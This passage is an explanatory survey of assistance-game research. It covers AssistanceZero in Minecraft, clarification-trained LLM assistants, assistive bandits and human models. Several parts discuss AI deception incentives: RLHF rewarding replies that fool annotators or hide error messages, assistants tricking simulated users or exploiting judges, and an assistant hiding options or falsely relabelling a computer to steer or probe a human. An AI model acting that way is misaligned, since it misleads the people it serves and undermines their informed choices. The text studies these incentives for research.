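- a probability for each block type at each location in the target house
- a probability for each action the human could take next

The first two outputs come from AlphaZero, and the last two are new. The third output is the assistant's belief about θ. It has about 11,000 numbers, one for each of ten block types at 1,100 locations, instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. This form can't represent a link between locations, such as "the walls are either all stone or all wood". But the reward for a block depends only on its own location, and when the human places some stone, the network can revise its predictions for all the walls.

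A single simulation in the search works like this:

1. The search picks the assistant action a with the highest Q(h, a) + c × π(a ∣ h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here h is the history, Q is the average result of trying a so far, π is the network's first output, and c is a constant. N(h, a) is the number of times the search has tried a from this point, and N(h) is the total for all actions. The second term favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried.
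2. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities and uses the game's rules to work out the next state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted block types.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it hasn't seen before. The network then makes new predictions for that history and estimates the reward still to come.
5. It adds this estimate to the rewards along the path, with discounting, and updates the averages Q.

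During training, the search runs 100 simulations for each decision, and the assistant then favours the actions the search tried most often. Because there are so many actions, the search first chooses a kind of action, such as placing a block, and then the location and block type.

The estimated reward for a block depends on which player places it. Suppose the network gives stone a probability of 0.7 at some location. If the assistant places stone there, the expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the human places it, her choice is evidence that stone belongs there, so the probability might rise to 0.95 and the expected reward to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The assistant's own choice provides no such evidence, because it chose without seeing θ.

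The network updates the belief along every simulated path, so the search can account for the benefit of waiting to see what the human does, which the QMDP rule in the corridor couldn't.

### Five terms in the training loss

A training loss is a number that measures a network's errors, and training adjusts the network to make it smaller. AssistanceZero's loss is a weighted sum of five terms, averaged over the steps of a game:

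| Output | What it should match | Measure of error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's action | The probabilities that the search arrived at | KL divergence | 1 |
| Reward to come | The discounted reward that followed | Squared difference | 0.01 |
| Block types | The true target house | −log of its predicted probability | 3 |
| Block types | The network's own earlier prediction | KL divergence | Rises from 0 to 30 |
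| Human's action | What the human did next | −log of its predicted probability | 1 |

The higher the probability the network gave the truth, the smaller the logarithmic error. It is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1.

The third term uses the true θ, which a CIRL robot never sees during a game. The training program can supply θ because it chose the house. After training, the assistant has to rely on its predictions.

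The fourth term keeps the network from changing its predictions too quickly. Without it, the network tended to fit the houses it had seen most recently, and the assistant's share of the house fell from about 25 to 18 percent, although both figures are uncertain by about 5 points. Without a memory of earlier moves, the assistant contributed nothing, as we would expect, since the human's earlier moves are its evidence about θ.

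### Results with the first human model

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 games with the same simulated human it had trained with, but on new houses. "Human actions" counts the blocks that the simulated human placed or broke:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
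| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human took about a fifth fewer actions and more of the house got built. The last row shows that by the end of training, the network could choose equally good actions without searching, so the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the game.

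### Eight models of a builder

These results depend on a simulated human, so the assistant might fail with real people if the simulation is unrealistic. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior, which were of three kinds.

Two models learned only from the reward. One was trained with PPO and the other with AlphaZero, both to build houses alone as efficiently as possible. The PPO model included some randomness and approximated the Boltzmann-rational human of the earlier cases.

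Three models used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what people do next. The data came from five people who built houses in 18 recorded sessions. In half the sessions they built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. One model learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both.

The last three used piKL, which starts from one of the cloned models and adds a tree search. The search looks for actions that earn more reward, but stays close to what the cloned model predicts.

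The table shows both reward-only models and the combined version of the other two kinds. Prediction error is the average −log of the probability that a model gave to a real person's next action, in the solo sessions:

| Model | Prediction error | House built alone after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
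| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

If these are natural logarithms, behaviour cloning typically assigned a person's next action a probability of about 15 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for AlphaZero and 0.0005 percent for PPO. Both reward-only models also built far faster than people did.

A likely reason for their poor predictions is that it is hard to predict how people work from the reward alone. A builder can place the blocks of a wall in many different orders for nearly the same reward. A program trained only on reward can settle on any efficient order, but people have their own habits, hesitate and make mistakes. The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes but assumes they depend on the reward.

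Behaviour cloning predicted people best but built too slowly. Small errors led it into situations that weren't in the recordings, where it made further errors. piKL predicted people almost as well and built about as fast as they did. When Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted it to follow the cloned model less closely in pursuit of reward, it built 60 percent of the house in five minutes, but its prediction error rose to 2.28.

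They also found that a cloned model with a memory predicted people better than one given only the current state. Using a memory departs from the paper's formal definition, in which the human's policy does not depend on past moves. The memory may help the model estimate how skilled a particular player is.

Finally, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two reward-only models did worst, and those trained with piKL generally did best. They chose the combined piKL model for the remaining experiments.

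Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern with chatbots in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained general conversational assistants with two kinds of simulated user: a language model instructed to play a user, and the same model after further training on real users' messages. In a study of 283 participants working on writing tasks, people preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one only 51 percent of the time, which could be chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the untrained one 58 percent of the time. In automated tests, a more capable role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that the more capable model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person. Similarly, the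 AlphaZero builder is better at Minecraft than people but predicts their actions poorly.

### Comparison with imitation

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants by imitation, following the first stages of training for chatbots and programming assistants. The "pretrained" assistant learned to predict human actions from 10,000 simulated games with the blueprint removed, and acted when it was confident about what the human would do next. The "fine-tuned" assistant then learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded sessions. All three assistants played with the piKL human:

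| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved 66 human actions, while the others saved 4 or 5. The piKL human took more actions than the first human model because it completed more of the house.

The fine-tuned model learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, so more recordings might have improved it. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the best result from the data they had. AssistanceZero also started from a small set of recordings, but used them to build a human model it could practise with on many other houses.

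### Sixteen people and their houses

Sixteen people took part in the final test. Each got a different house, built it once for practice, and then built it four more times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player. The order varied to balance out the benefit of practice, and the participants didn't know which assistant they had. None of the assistants had seen the houses before.

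Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the fine-tuned assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. The 90 percent confidence intervals are ±0.3 to 0.5 points. People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). The study had sixteen participants, enough to show that the assistant helped but too few to measure the benefit precisely.

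Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page, it builds the stone walls one block too high. The human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps remove the rest, although nobody programmed it to do so. Breaking a block is evidence about θ, and the network had learned that a wall too high in one place is probably too high elsewhere. In another example, the human starts a roof and then works on something else while the assistant continues it.

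### A fixed partner and a finished blueprint

The human model stays fixed while AssistanceZero trains, so the assistant is trained to find a best response to that model. A CIRL solution is the best pair of policies, which may require the human to behave differently too. The human and assistant might do better if the human always marked the corners and height of the house first, but training can't produce such an agreement. The piKL human model plans as if the assistant will do nothing, and it teaches only as much as the people in the recordings did.

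*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a simpler repeated game in which both players learn. With its algorithms, the players' average shortfall from about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of the best fixed pair of strategies' reward approaches zero. Halving the shortfall takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players share a source of random numbers. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, which is still impractical with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

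A fixed model can also become less accurate as the assistant improves. The people in the recordings built alone or with a skilled human helper, and they might react differently to a program that makes unfamiliar mistakes. Suh and colleagues describe the same risk for simulated chatbot users and suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes.

The comparison with chatbot training is incomplete because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually apply RLHF after fine-tuning. People compare an assistant's responses, and training favours the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues' plain-language summary still describes the alternative they tested as "similar techniques to ChatGPT". They explain that over half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and that it is hard for a person to judge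 whether a step to the left was better than a step up. They also point out that fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF in language models, but this is weak evidence about Minecraft, where fine-tuning barely helped. The results therefore don't show that assistance games beat RLHF, although Laidlaw and colleagues propose using assistance games instead of RLHF for language models.

Finally, the human in this game has a complete blueprint from the start. Real clients often decide on details as they see the building take shape, and may want things that no blueprint records, such as a quiet bedroom. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025) makes this objection about a grocery assistant, whose designers can't anticipate every allergy, diet or preference for local food. In Minecraft, 10⁴⁰⁰ goals are enough because the designers knew before training began that every goal would be an arrangement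 of the same ten block types.

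## Language-model assistants: where the reward sits in their training

Like the Minecraft assistant, a chat assistant has to work out what its user wants, but its evidence is what she writes. Developers already train chat assistants with reinforcement learning, but the standard set-up puts the reward in a different place than CIRL does.

### Text as a state

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

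This transition function is trivial, but there are too many states for value iteration. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. Training therefore uses methods such as PPO, which learn from a sample of scored replies. Because the state contains the whole text, the final reward can depend on anything in it, and the problem with the blinds in two rooms doesn't arise.

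If we treat a whole reply as one action, the MDP has only one step. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) models training on human preferences this way. Each episode starts with a prompt and ends after one reply, so there is no later state to plan for.

Agents are language models that call tools such as a search engine or a booking system, and they need many steps. The same survey models them with a POMDP, because an agent that looks up flights sees the search results but not the airline's whole database.

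A language-model agent in training usually knows its goal but not the full state of the world. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), for instance, the model receives a description of its goal at the start and a reward at the end if it succeeds. A CIRL robot, by contrast, sees the state of the world but not the goal.

### A reward settled in advance

In RLHF, developers use people's comparisons of replies to fit a reward model, a network that predicts which reply people would prefer. They then train the assistant to maximise the reward model's score as if it were the true reward. This resembles the older method of first inferring a reward by IRL and then planning with it. But the reward is inferred before the assistant is used, and from the comparisons of annotators, who may not want what the user wants.

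For tasks with checkable answers, an answer key or a set of tests supplies the reward. The model doesn't see the tests while it works, so in a sense part of the reward is hidden from it. But the prompt is supposed to state the task completely, and the model usually has nobody to ask.

Suppose someone asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, and 60 percent of people who ask this mean the men's team. If a reply gets a reward of 1 for answering the intended question and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.6 for giving the men's total, 0.4 for giving the women's total, and 0 for asking "men's or women's?" The best single reply is therefore the men's total. If the conversation can continue and an extra turn reduces the reward by 0.1, asking first and then answering the intended question gets 0.9. The robot in the corridor had the same choice between picking an end at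 once and waiting for the person's first step.

Annotators in RLHF can prefer a clarifying question, and the reward model would then give it a high score. That score would reflect how useful the question looked to the annotators, because the conversation stops before anyone finds out whether it helped. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that annotators can be fooled into approving unhelpful replies, which gives the assistant an incentive to mislead.

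### The conversation as an assistance game

In a CIRL version, the user is a second player whose goal is θ, and the score depends on that goal:

| | RLHF on single replies | Agent with a checkable task | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's action | One reply | A message or a tool call | A message, and perhaps a tool call |
| User's part | Writes the prompt | Often only sets the task | Sends messages throughout |
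| Goal | Whatever the prompt conveys | Stated at the start | θ, known only to the user |
| Reward | Predicted preference of annotators | Result of a test | Success judged against θ |

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a recipe for building such a game, as a proposal for future work that they haven't tested:

1. Collect many written descriptions of tasks that people might want done, and draw one as θ for each conversation.
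2. Prompt a language model to play a user with that task, perhaps after further training on real chats.
3. Let the user and the assistant take turns until the user ends the conversation. The state is all the messages so far.
4. Have another language model, which can read the task description, judge whether the assistant completed the task.

If θ is a set of tests for a program, some of them could be hidden from the simulated user, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the user hadn't noticed. An assistant that tricked the simulated user into thinking the task was finished would still get a low score from the judge.

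This second argument assumes that the judge is harder to fool than the user. The judge's score is still a proxy for what the user wants, although it is based on more information than an annotator's first impression. Suh and colleagues also trained assistants with language-model judges, but tested the assistants with different judges because an assistant can learn to exploit the biases of the judge it trained with.

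Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) state in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. Several experiments nevertheless include most of the parts of an assistance game, usually not under that name.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, gave a simulated user a goal g that the assistant couldn't see, such as an article to reproduce, a program to write or a maths problem to solve. The simulated user was GPT-4o-mini, prompted to play a person. To score a reply m, the training program simulated the next few turns and computed

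value of m = E[task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity]

The task score compares the final result with the goal. λ sets how strongly the second term penalises long conversations, and a language-model judge rates the interactivity. This is an approximate Q-value for a known θ, because it measures the value of a reply given how the conversation is likely to continue. The training program can calculate it because it has access to g, and the assistant learns to prefer replies with higher values.

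Wu and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They compared it with the untrained model and with one that they had simply told to ask questions:

| Assistant | Documents (BLEU) | Code that passes its tests | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Told to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained on simulated conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

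BLEU measures how closely the wording matches the target article. The trained assistant did best on all three tasks, though it still failed most of the programming and maths problems.

CIRL needs no separate bonus for asking questions, but the interactivity term here adds one, so part of the change in behaviour may come from that bonus. The bonus can't explain all of it, because an assistant trained on the same reward terms without simulated future turns did worse. In one example, a user wanted a program to split a file into words. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred a complete program that made several wrong assumptions to a reply that first asked about them. When the scoring included two or three more turns, the reply that asked scored much higher.

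Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of the three assistants. The training raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent, and people finished 10.4 percent sooner than with the untrained model. The assistant that had only been told to ask questions was the slowest, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same ones. Someone who used the trained assistant also had to repeat information.

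### Putting a price on questions

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, made the cost of asking explicit. A program draws one interpretation of an ambiguous question, such as the one about Louisville, and shows it only to a simulated user. The assistant can answer, list answers for several interpretations, or ask first. Its reward is

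accuracy − α × questions asked − β × words in the answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the assistant's prompt includes α and β. Asking is worthwhile if it raises the expected accuracy by more than α.

A lucky guess can earn a high reward in a single conversation. Berant and colleagues therefore sampled many conversations for each question and found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all the question's interpretations. They trained the assistant only on conversations that followed this sequence. The training conversations were thus chosen by the value of a policy under uncertainty about θ, as a CIRL robot's planner would calculate it.

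On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained assistant's average reward was 54.3. The same model scored 45.5 when it always asked, 42.4 when it always answered directly, and 11.5 when it had only a prompt explaining the reward. The trained assistant also asked less often as α rose, including at values it hadn't seen in training.

Two stronger Google models, both from 2025, were given instructions in the prompt but weren't trained for the task. As α rose from 0 to 20, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from asking in 24 percent of conversations to asking in 50 percent. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less, going from 34 to 22 percent, but it listed several answers so often that its reward on ambiguous general-knowledge questions was −19.9, compared with 6.6 for the much smaller trained model. We can't tell from these results how well later models follow such instructions.

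### Do the assistants ask better questions?

An assistant can ask more questions without getting better at noticing when it needs to, so a fairer test is how much more often it asks when a question is ambiguous than when it is clear. The first two rows below come from a test by Wu and colleagues on reading-comprehension questions that the assistant wasn't trained on. The other rows come from Berant and colleagues and are averaged over different penalties for asking.

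| Test | Assistant | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Untrained | 16% | 10% | 7 points |
| | Trained | 53% | 28% | 25 points |
| General knowledge | Prompt only | 67% | 65% | 2 points |
| | Trained | 40% | 26% | 14 points |
| Financial documents | Prompt only | 18% | 5% | 13 points |
| | Trained | 43% | 21% | 22 points |

Training widened the difference in all three tests, so the assistants became better at choosing when to ask. They also asked many unnecessary questions. In the two lower tests, some of these were harmless because asking carried no penalty in a third of the conversations.

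Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded the content of the question directly. Their small "clarifier" model watches an agent handle shop or airline requests and can put a question to the user. Its reward is

log P(goal ∣ conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal ∣ conversation)

divided by the length of the goal's description. If the answer doubles the probability that the model gives to the true goal, the reward is 0.69 before this division. Not asking earns 0, and a distracting exchange can earn less than that.

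With training, the clarifier went from asking 4.2 questions per task to 1.3, and the agent's success rate rose from 14.9 to 17.8 percent. Without a clarifier, the agent succeeded on 15.4 percent of tasks. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. With only 165 test tasks, differences of a few points are uncertain.

Deng and colleagues also gave the first agent the user's full goal from the start, and it succeeded only 18 percent of the time. The clarifier had therefore reversed nearly all of the drop in success rate caused by hiding the goal, and most of the remaining failures had other causes.

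This reward measures information, whether or not it leads to better actions. In the paperclip game, the most informative policy wasn't the most rewarding one, and a clarifier with this reward could likewise ask about a detail that doesn't affect the booking.

### Simulated users and real ones

All these assistants were trained with simulated users. Suh and colleagues describe the user as the environment's transition function, because the user's reply determines the next state of the conversation. A language model playing a user is cooperative and predictable, so the assistant is trained on only a narrow range of what people might write.

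They tested each assistant with a simulated user it hadn't trained with. An assistant that had practised with a model playing the user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that model, but 72.9 with a simulator trained on real users' messages. An assistant that had practised with the realistic simulator scored 88.7 with the role-playing model and 82.5 with the realistic simulator. A good score with the simulator used in training is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant will do with anyone else.

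Their finding that role-play training brought no clear benefit with real people seems to conflict with the study by Wu and colleagues, where people preferred an assistant trained that way. The two studies used similar writing tasks but different assistants, training methods and rewards, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

A simulated user can also be too helpful. Deng and colleagues found that if the simulator revealed its goal in response to any question, the clarifier could earn a high reward by asking vague questions. They switched to a stricter simulator that gives information only when the question is specific and relevant.

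Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite problem in *Not Every User Says It All*, where users' messages arrive incomplete. Each sentence in the simulated user's replies had a chance of up to 40 percent of being replaced with "[inaudible]", and the user didn't know what the agent had missed. On one set of shopping tasks, an agent trained with clear users succeeded 53.9 percent of the time with clear users and 41.2 percent of the time with the most incomplete messages.

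Training with incomplete messages didn't reliably help. On the same tasks, an agent trained that way reached only 39.2 percent. Telling agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a gap, but raised or lowered success on booking tasks by less than two points. Asking a single question at the right moment helped far more than asking after every gap.

Bao and colleagues had the agent write down, before each action, what the task needed, what was missing and how it was filling the gap. The training program used these notes to find turns in different conversations where the agent was in the same situation, then gave more credit to the actions that had led to better results. This raised success on the booking tasks by 4.8 points for a smaller model and 6.7 for a larger one, compared with a standard method that gives every turn in a conversation the same credit.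 These gains are about as large as the 6.1-point spread between three runs of a single set-up.

Better simulators may reduce some of these problems. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator by rewarding replies that a judge can't distinguish from the real user's. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) adds ratings of each reply from the simulated user's point of view, so the score doesn't have to come from an outside judge.

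### Doubt without a game

An assistant can take uncertainty into account without being trained in an assistance game. Deng and colleagues tested the large model DeepSeek-V3.1 as a clarifier without any special training. The agent succeeded 18.1 percent of the time, slightly more than with the trained clarifier, but DeepSeek-V3.1 asked three times as many questions.

Ma and colleagues' method uses only prompting to maintain an explicit belief about the user's goals. One language model proposes goals from the conversation, and another compares them in pairs to estimate which are more likely. A third chooses the next action or question based on the most likely goals. In shopping, household and programming tasks, at least one version of the method did as well as or better than a model that only read the whole conversation, though it cost somewhat more to run. The scores came mostly from language-model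 judges.

In a separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the pairwise comparisons always picked a correct goal when the 20 candidates included one. Asking a model directly for the most likely goal succeeded about 60 percent of the time. When the system had to generate its own candidates, the pairwise method fell to 33 percent, no better than the simpler methods. Like the heating robot that considered only "warmer" and "cooler", it cannot pick a goal that is missing from its candidates.

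The present method's disadvantage is also smaller when a prompt states the goal clearly. Suh and colleagues found that a more realistic simulated user produced a much better assistant for creative writing, but made no significant difference in maths and programming, where success depended mostly on solving the problem. In such tasks, a test fixed in advance may be close to the true reward, and a simulated conversation adds computation and another source of error.

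*DiscoverLLM* (2026) objects that training with hidden goals assumes users have a fully formed goal that the right question can bring out. For open-ended work, this is the same limit that the finished blueprints have in Minecraft.

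## Games that drop one of CIRL's assumptions

CIRL assumes that the human knows θ from the start, so it doesn't fit a user whose goal isn't fully formed. It also assumes that both players see the state and know the transition function, that θ stays constant, and that the players can agree on their policies beforehand. Researchers have studied dropping each of these assumptions, and one group has tried to avoid inferring θ at all.

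### A person who is still learning what she likes

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a human who discovers her preferences by trying things out. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, each with a fixed but unknown average reward. The arms might be different ways to arrange a desk. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

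1. The human names the arm she wants.
2. The robot sees her choice and pulls that arm or another one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward it gave. The robot doesn't see the reward.

If the human knew which arm was best and only occasionally named the wrong one, the robot could pull the arm she had named most often, and its expected regret would stay below a fixed limit however long the game lasted. A human who has to learn from rewards can't do as well in general, because her regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

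The same robot can fail with a human who is learning. Suppose her old desk arrangement is worth 0.5 a day, while a new one is worth 1 on 80 percent of days and 0 on the rest. If her first day with the new arrangement is worth 0, she asks for the old one again. Once the old arrangement is her most frequent request, the robot chooses it too. She then learns nothing more about the new arrangement, so neither of them tries it again.

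The robot can avoid this by experimenting on her behalf. It pulls each arm occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm she has named most. As long as the arm with the best average reward so far is the one she names most often, the share of rounds spent on inferior arms approaches zero.

A person who does worse alone can be easier to help. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, and a "win-stay, lose-shift" player names the same arm again after a 1 and a random other arm after a 0. Alone, she does poorly in the long run because she leaves the best arm whenever it gives a 0. But the robot can infer every reward from whether she repeats the arm it just pulled, so it can follow the optimal bandit strategy as if it saw the rewards itself.

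Chan and colleagues trained robots to help simulated learners in games with four arms and 50 rounds. The table shows how help changed the total reward, first for a robot with the right model of the learner and then for one that thought she already knew the best arm:

| Human's strategy | Right model | Robot thinks she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Upper credible limit, a model of how people play | +2.43 | +1.28 |
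| Best arm so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Thompson sampling, which picks each arm as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index, close to optimal alone | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the robot's help, the win-stay, lose-shift player's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. The Gittins player did slightly worse with help than without it, because training had found only an approximately optimal robot.

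The benefit depends on how much the human's choices reveal. To pick the best of N arms with an error probability of at most f, the robot needs at least (1 − f) log₂N − 1 bits of information from her choices. With four arms and f = 0.1, that is 0.8 bits. In the simulations, strategies whose first five choices carried more information about the best arm led to lower regret when the robot helped (r = −0.82).

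Win-stay, lose-shift is less attractive if the players take turns pulling arms, because the human then has to use a real pull to send each signal. The table uses simple strategies in place of real people's behaviour, so it doesn't show how much a real learner would gain. It does suggest that mistaking a learner for an expert hurts performance. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports that a robot making a similar mistake in a grid world inferred the reward poorly at first and improved as the learner's behaviour settled.

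### An assistant that hides things from the human

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, keep a human who knows θ but let each player see only part of the world. Their model adds two parts to the CIRL tuple:

- Ωᴴ and Ωᴬ are the sets of observations that the human and the assistant can receive.
- O(oᴴ, oᴬ ∣ s′, aᴴ, aᴬ) is the probability of what each player observes after their actions lead to state s′.

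The partially observable off-switch game has the same kind of two-sided private information. The assistant may know things that the human doesn't, so the shortcut from the cooking case no longer applies in general. Finding the best pair of policies is as hard as it is for any two-player Dec-POMDP.

An optimal assistant sometimes shows the human more than it has to. Suppose it installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. With logging off, she can't tell whether it worked, and the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success, and her average payoff rises from 0 to 0.5. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which can give an assistant an incentive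 to hide error messages.

In other games, every optimal assistant hides information from the human by interfering with her observations. An action interferes if another action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but would give her a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if she could reproduce the second from the first, perhaps by adding randomness, but not the reverse.

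An assistant may interfere because it knows something it can't tell the human. Suppose a human sees a list of three versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Only one works with her other programs, and only the assistant knows which. It can't send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list. If it leaves the list alone, she picks the right version a third of the time. If it removes the two that don't work, she always picks the right one.

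This is consistent with the theorem that free information never lowers the value of a decision, because she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one if she knows how the assistant chooses what to remove. The assistant's policy as a whole therefore doesn't reduce her information. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference at the level of the whole policy. The assistant also doesn't need to hide individual items if it has no private information, or if it can send the human unlimited free messages. The researchers warn that the second condition is hard to meet in practice, since messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

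The assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose the human must choose between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. She slightly prefers one maker, and she has a strong preference, unknown to the assistant, about whether a computer is built for graphics chips. The assistant relabels one of the computers as built for graphics chips and watches which she picks. She may get the maker she likes less this time, but the assistant can use what it learned to choose well for her later.

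This incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preference, or if she uses her choice as a code, for example by picking the first computer to mean "graphics" regardless of who made it. Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible because she and the assistant would have to agree on it first, and she would have to ignore her preference between the available computers.

Human error provides a third incentive. A human has to pick one of two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so its average value is 4. For a Boltzmann-rational human with a reliability of 1, the expected rewards are:

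- Manual: ½ × (0.731 × 1 + 0.999 × 7) = 3.86
- Summary: 0.982 × 4 = 3.93

The summary does better because it hides how little is sometimes at stake, and the Boltzmann rule assumes that people are careless when they know a choice matters little. The manual's length plays no part in this calculation, although Emmons and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread a long manual. Emmons and colleagues also prove that such games exist for every finite level of reliability, even if neither player has private information.

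The paper uses the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs about the world. Few users would know the policy, though, and someone who believed the false graphics label would be wrong about the machine.

In simulations, a human chose among five products, each worth the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. She saw the first number for each product, and the assistant saw some of the second numbers. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her. When she was more reliable, hiding products also removed information she could have used. An assistant with no private information did worse with each additional product it hid, as the theory predicts.

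### When the human misjudges the controls

Both players in a CIRL game know the transition function, so the robot can assume that the human's actions make sense given how the world really works. Suppose the person in the corridor now steers a cart with two buttons, and wrongly believes that "left" moves it right. She wants the kitchen, on the right, and presses the button she thinks is correct with probability 0.9. Starting from even odds, a press of "left" leads to one of two conclusions:

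- If the robot assumes she knows the controls, P(office) = 0.9.
- If the robot knows what she believes, P(kitchen) = 0.9.

More evidence makes the first robot worse. After three presses of "left", it is 99.9 percent sure of the wrong destination.

A real person would soon notice reversed buttons, but subtler mistakes can last. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, cite evidence that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. They propose to estimate the transition function that the human has in mind, T̂, from her actions. The human acts according to

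π(a ∣ s) ∝ exp Q(s, a), with Q(s, a) = E[R + γV(s′)], where s′ follows T̂

Here V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over her available actions, a smoothed version of the maximum in the Bellman equation. The method searches for the T̂ that makes her observed actions most probable.

One action can have several explanations, though. A user who presses "left" may want the office and know the controls, or may want the kitchen and mistakenly think the controls are reversed. So Reddy and colleagues first watch the user do tasks with known rewards. One task isn't enough, because a T̂ in which every action leads straight to the goal could explain anything the user did. They use several tasks, and can also restrict T̂ to outcomes possible in the real world.

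Once the robot has an estimate of T̂, it can use it in IRL to infer rewards in new tasks. It can also help the user without knowing the reward, by inferring where she expected her action to lead and choosing an action that actually leads there. For example, if she presses "left" expecting the cart to move right, the robot moves it right.

In a simulated grid world, standard IRL couldn't recover the reward from a misguided user's behaviour unless it used the estimated T̂. Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The estimated dynamics explained their actions better than the real dynamics did, and an assistant could use the estimate to help people land. The approach treats the user's mistaken belief as fixed, so it suits someone who has practised and still finds the controls unintuitive, but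 not a beginner whose beliefs change with every attempt.

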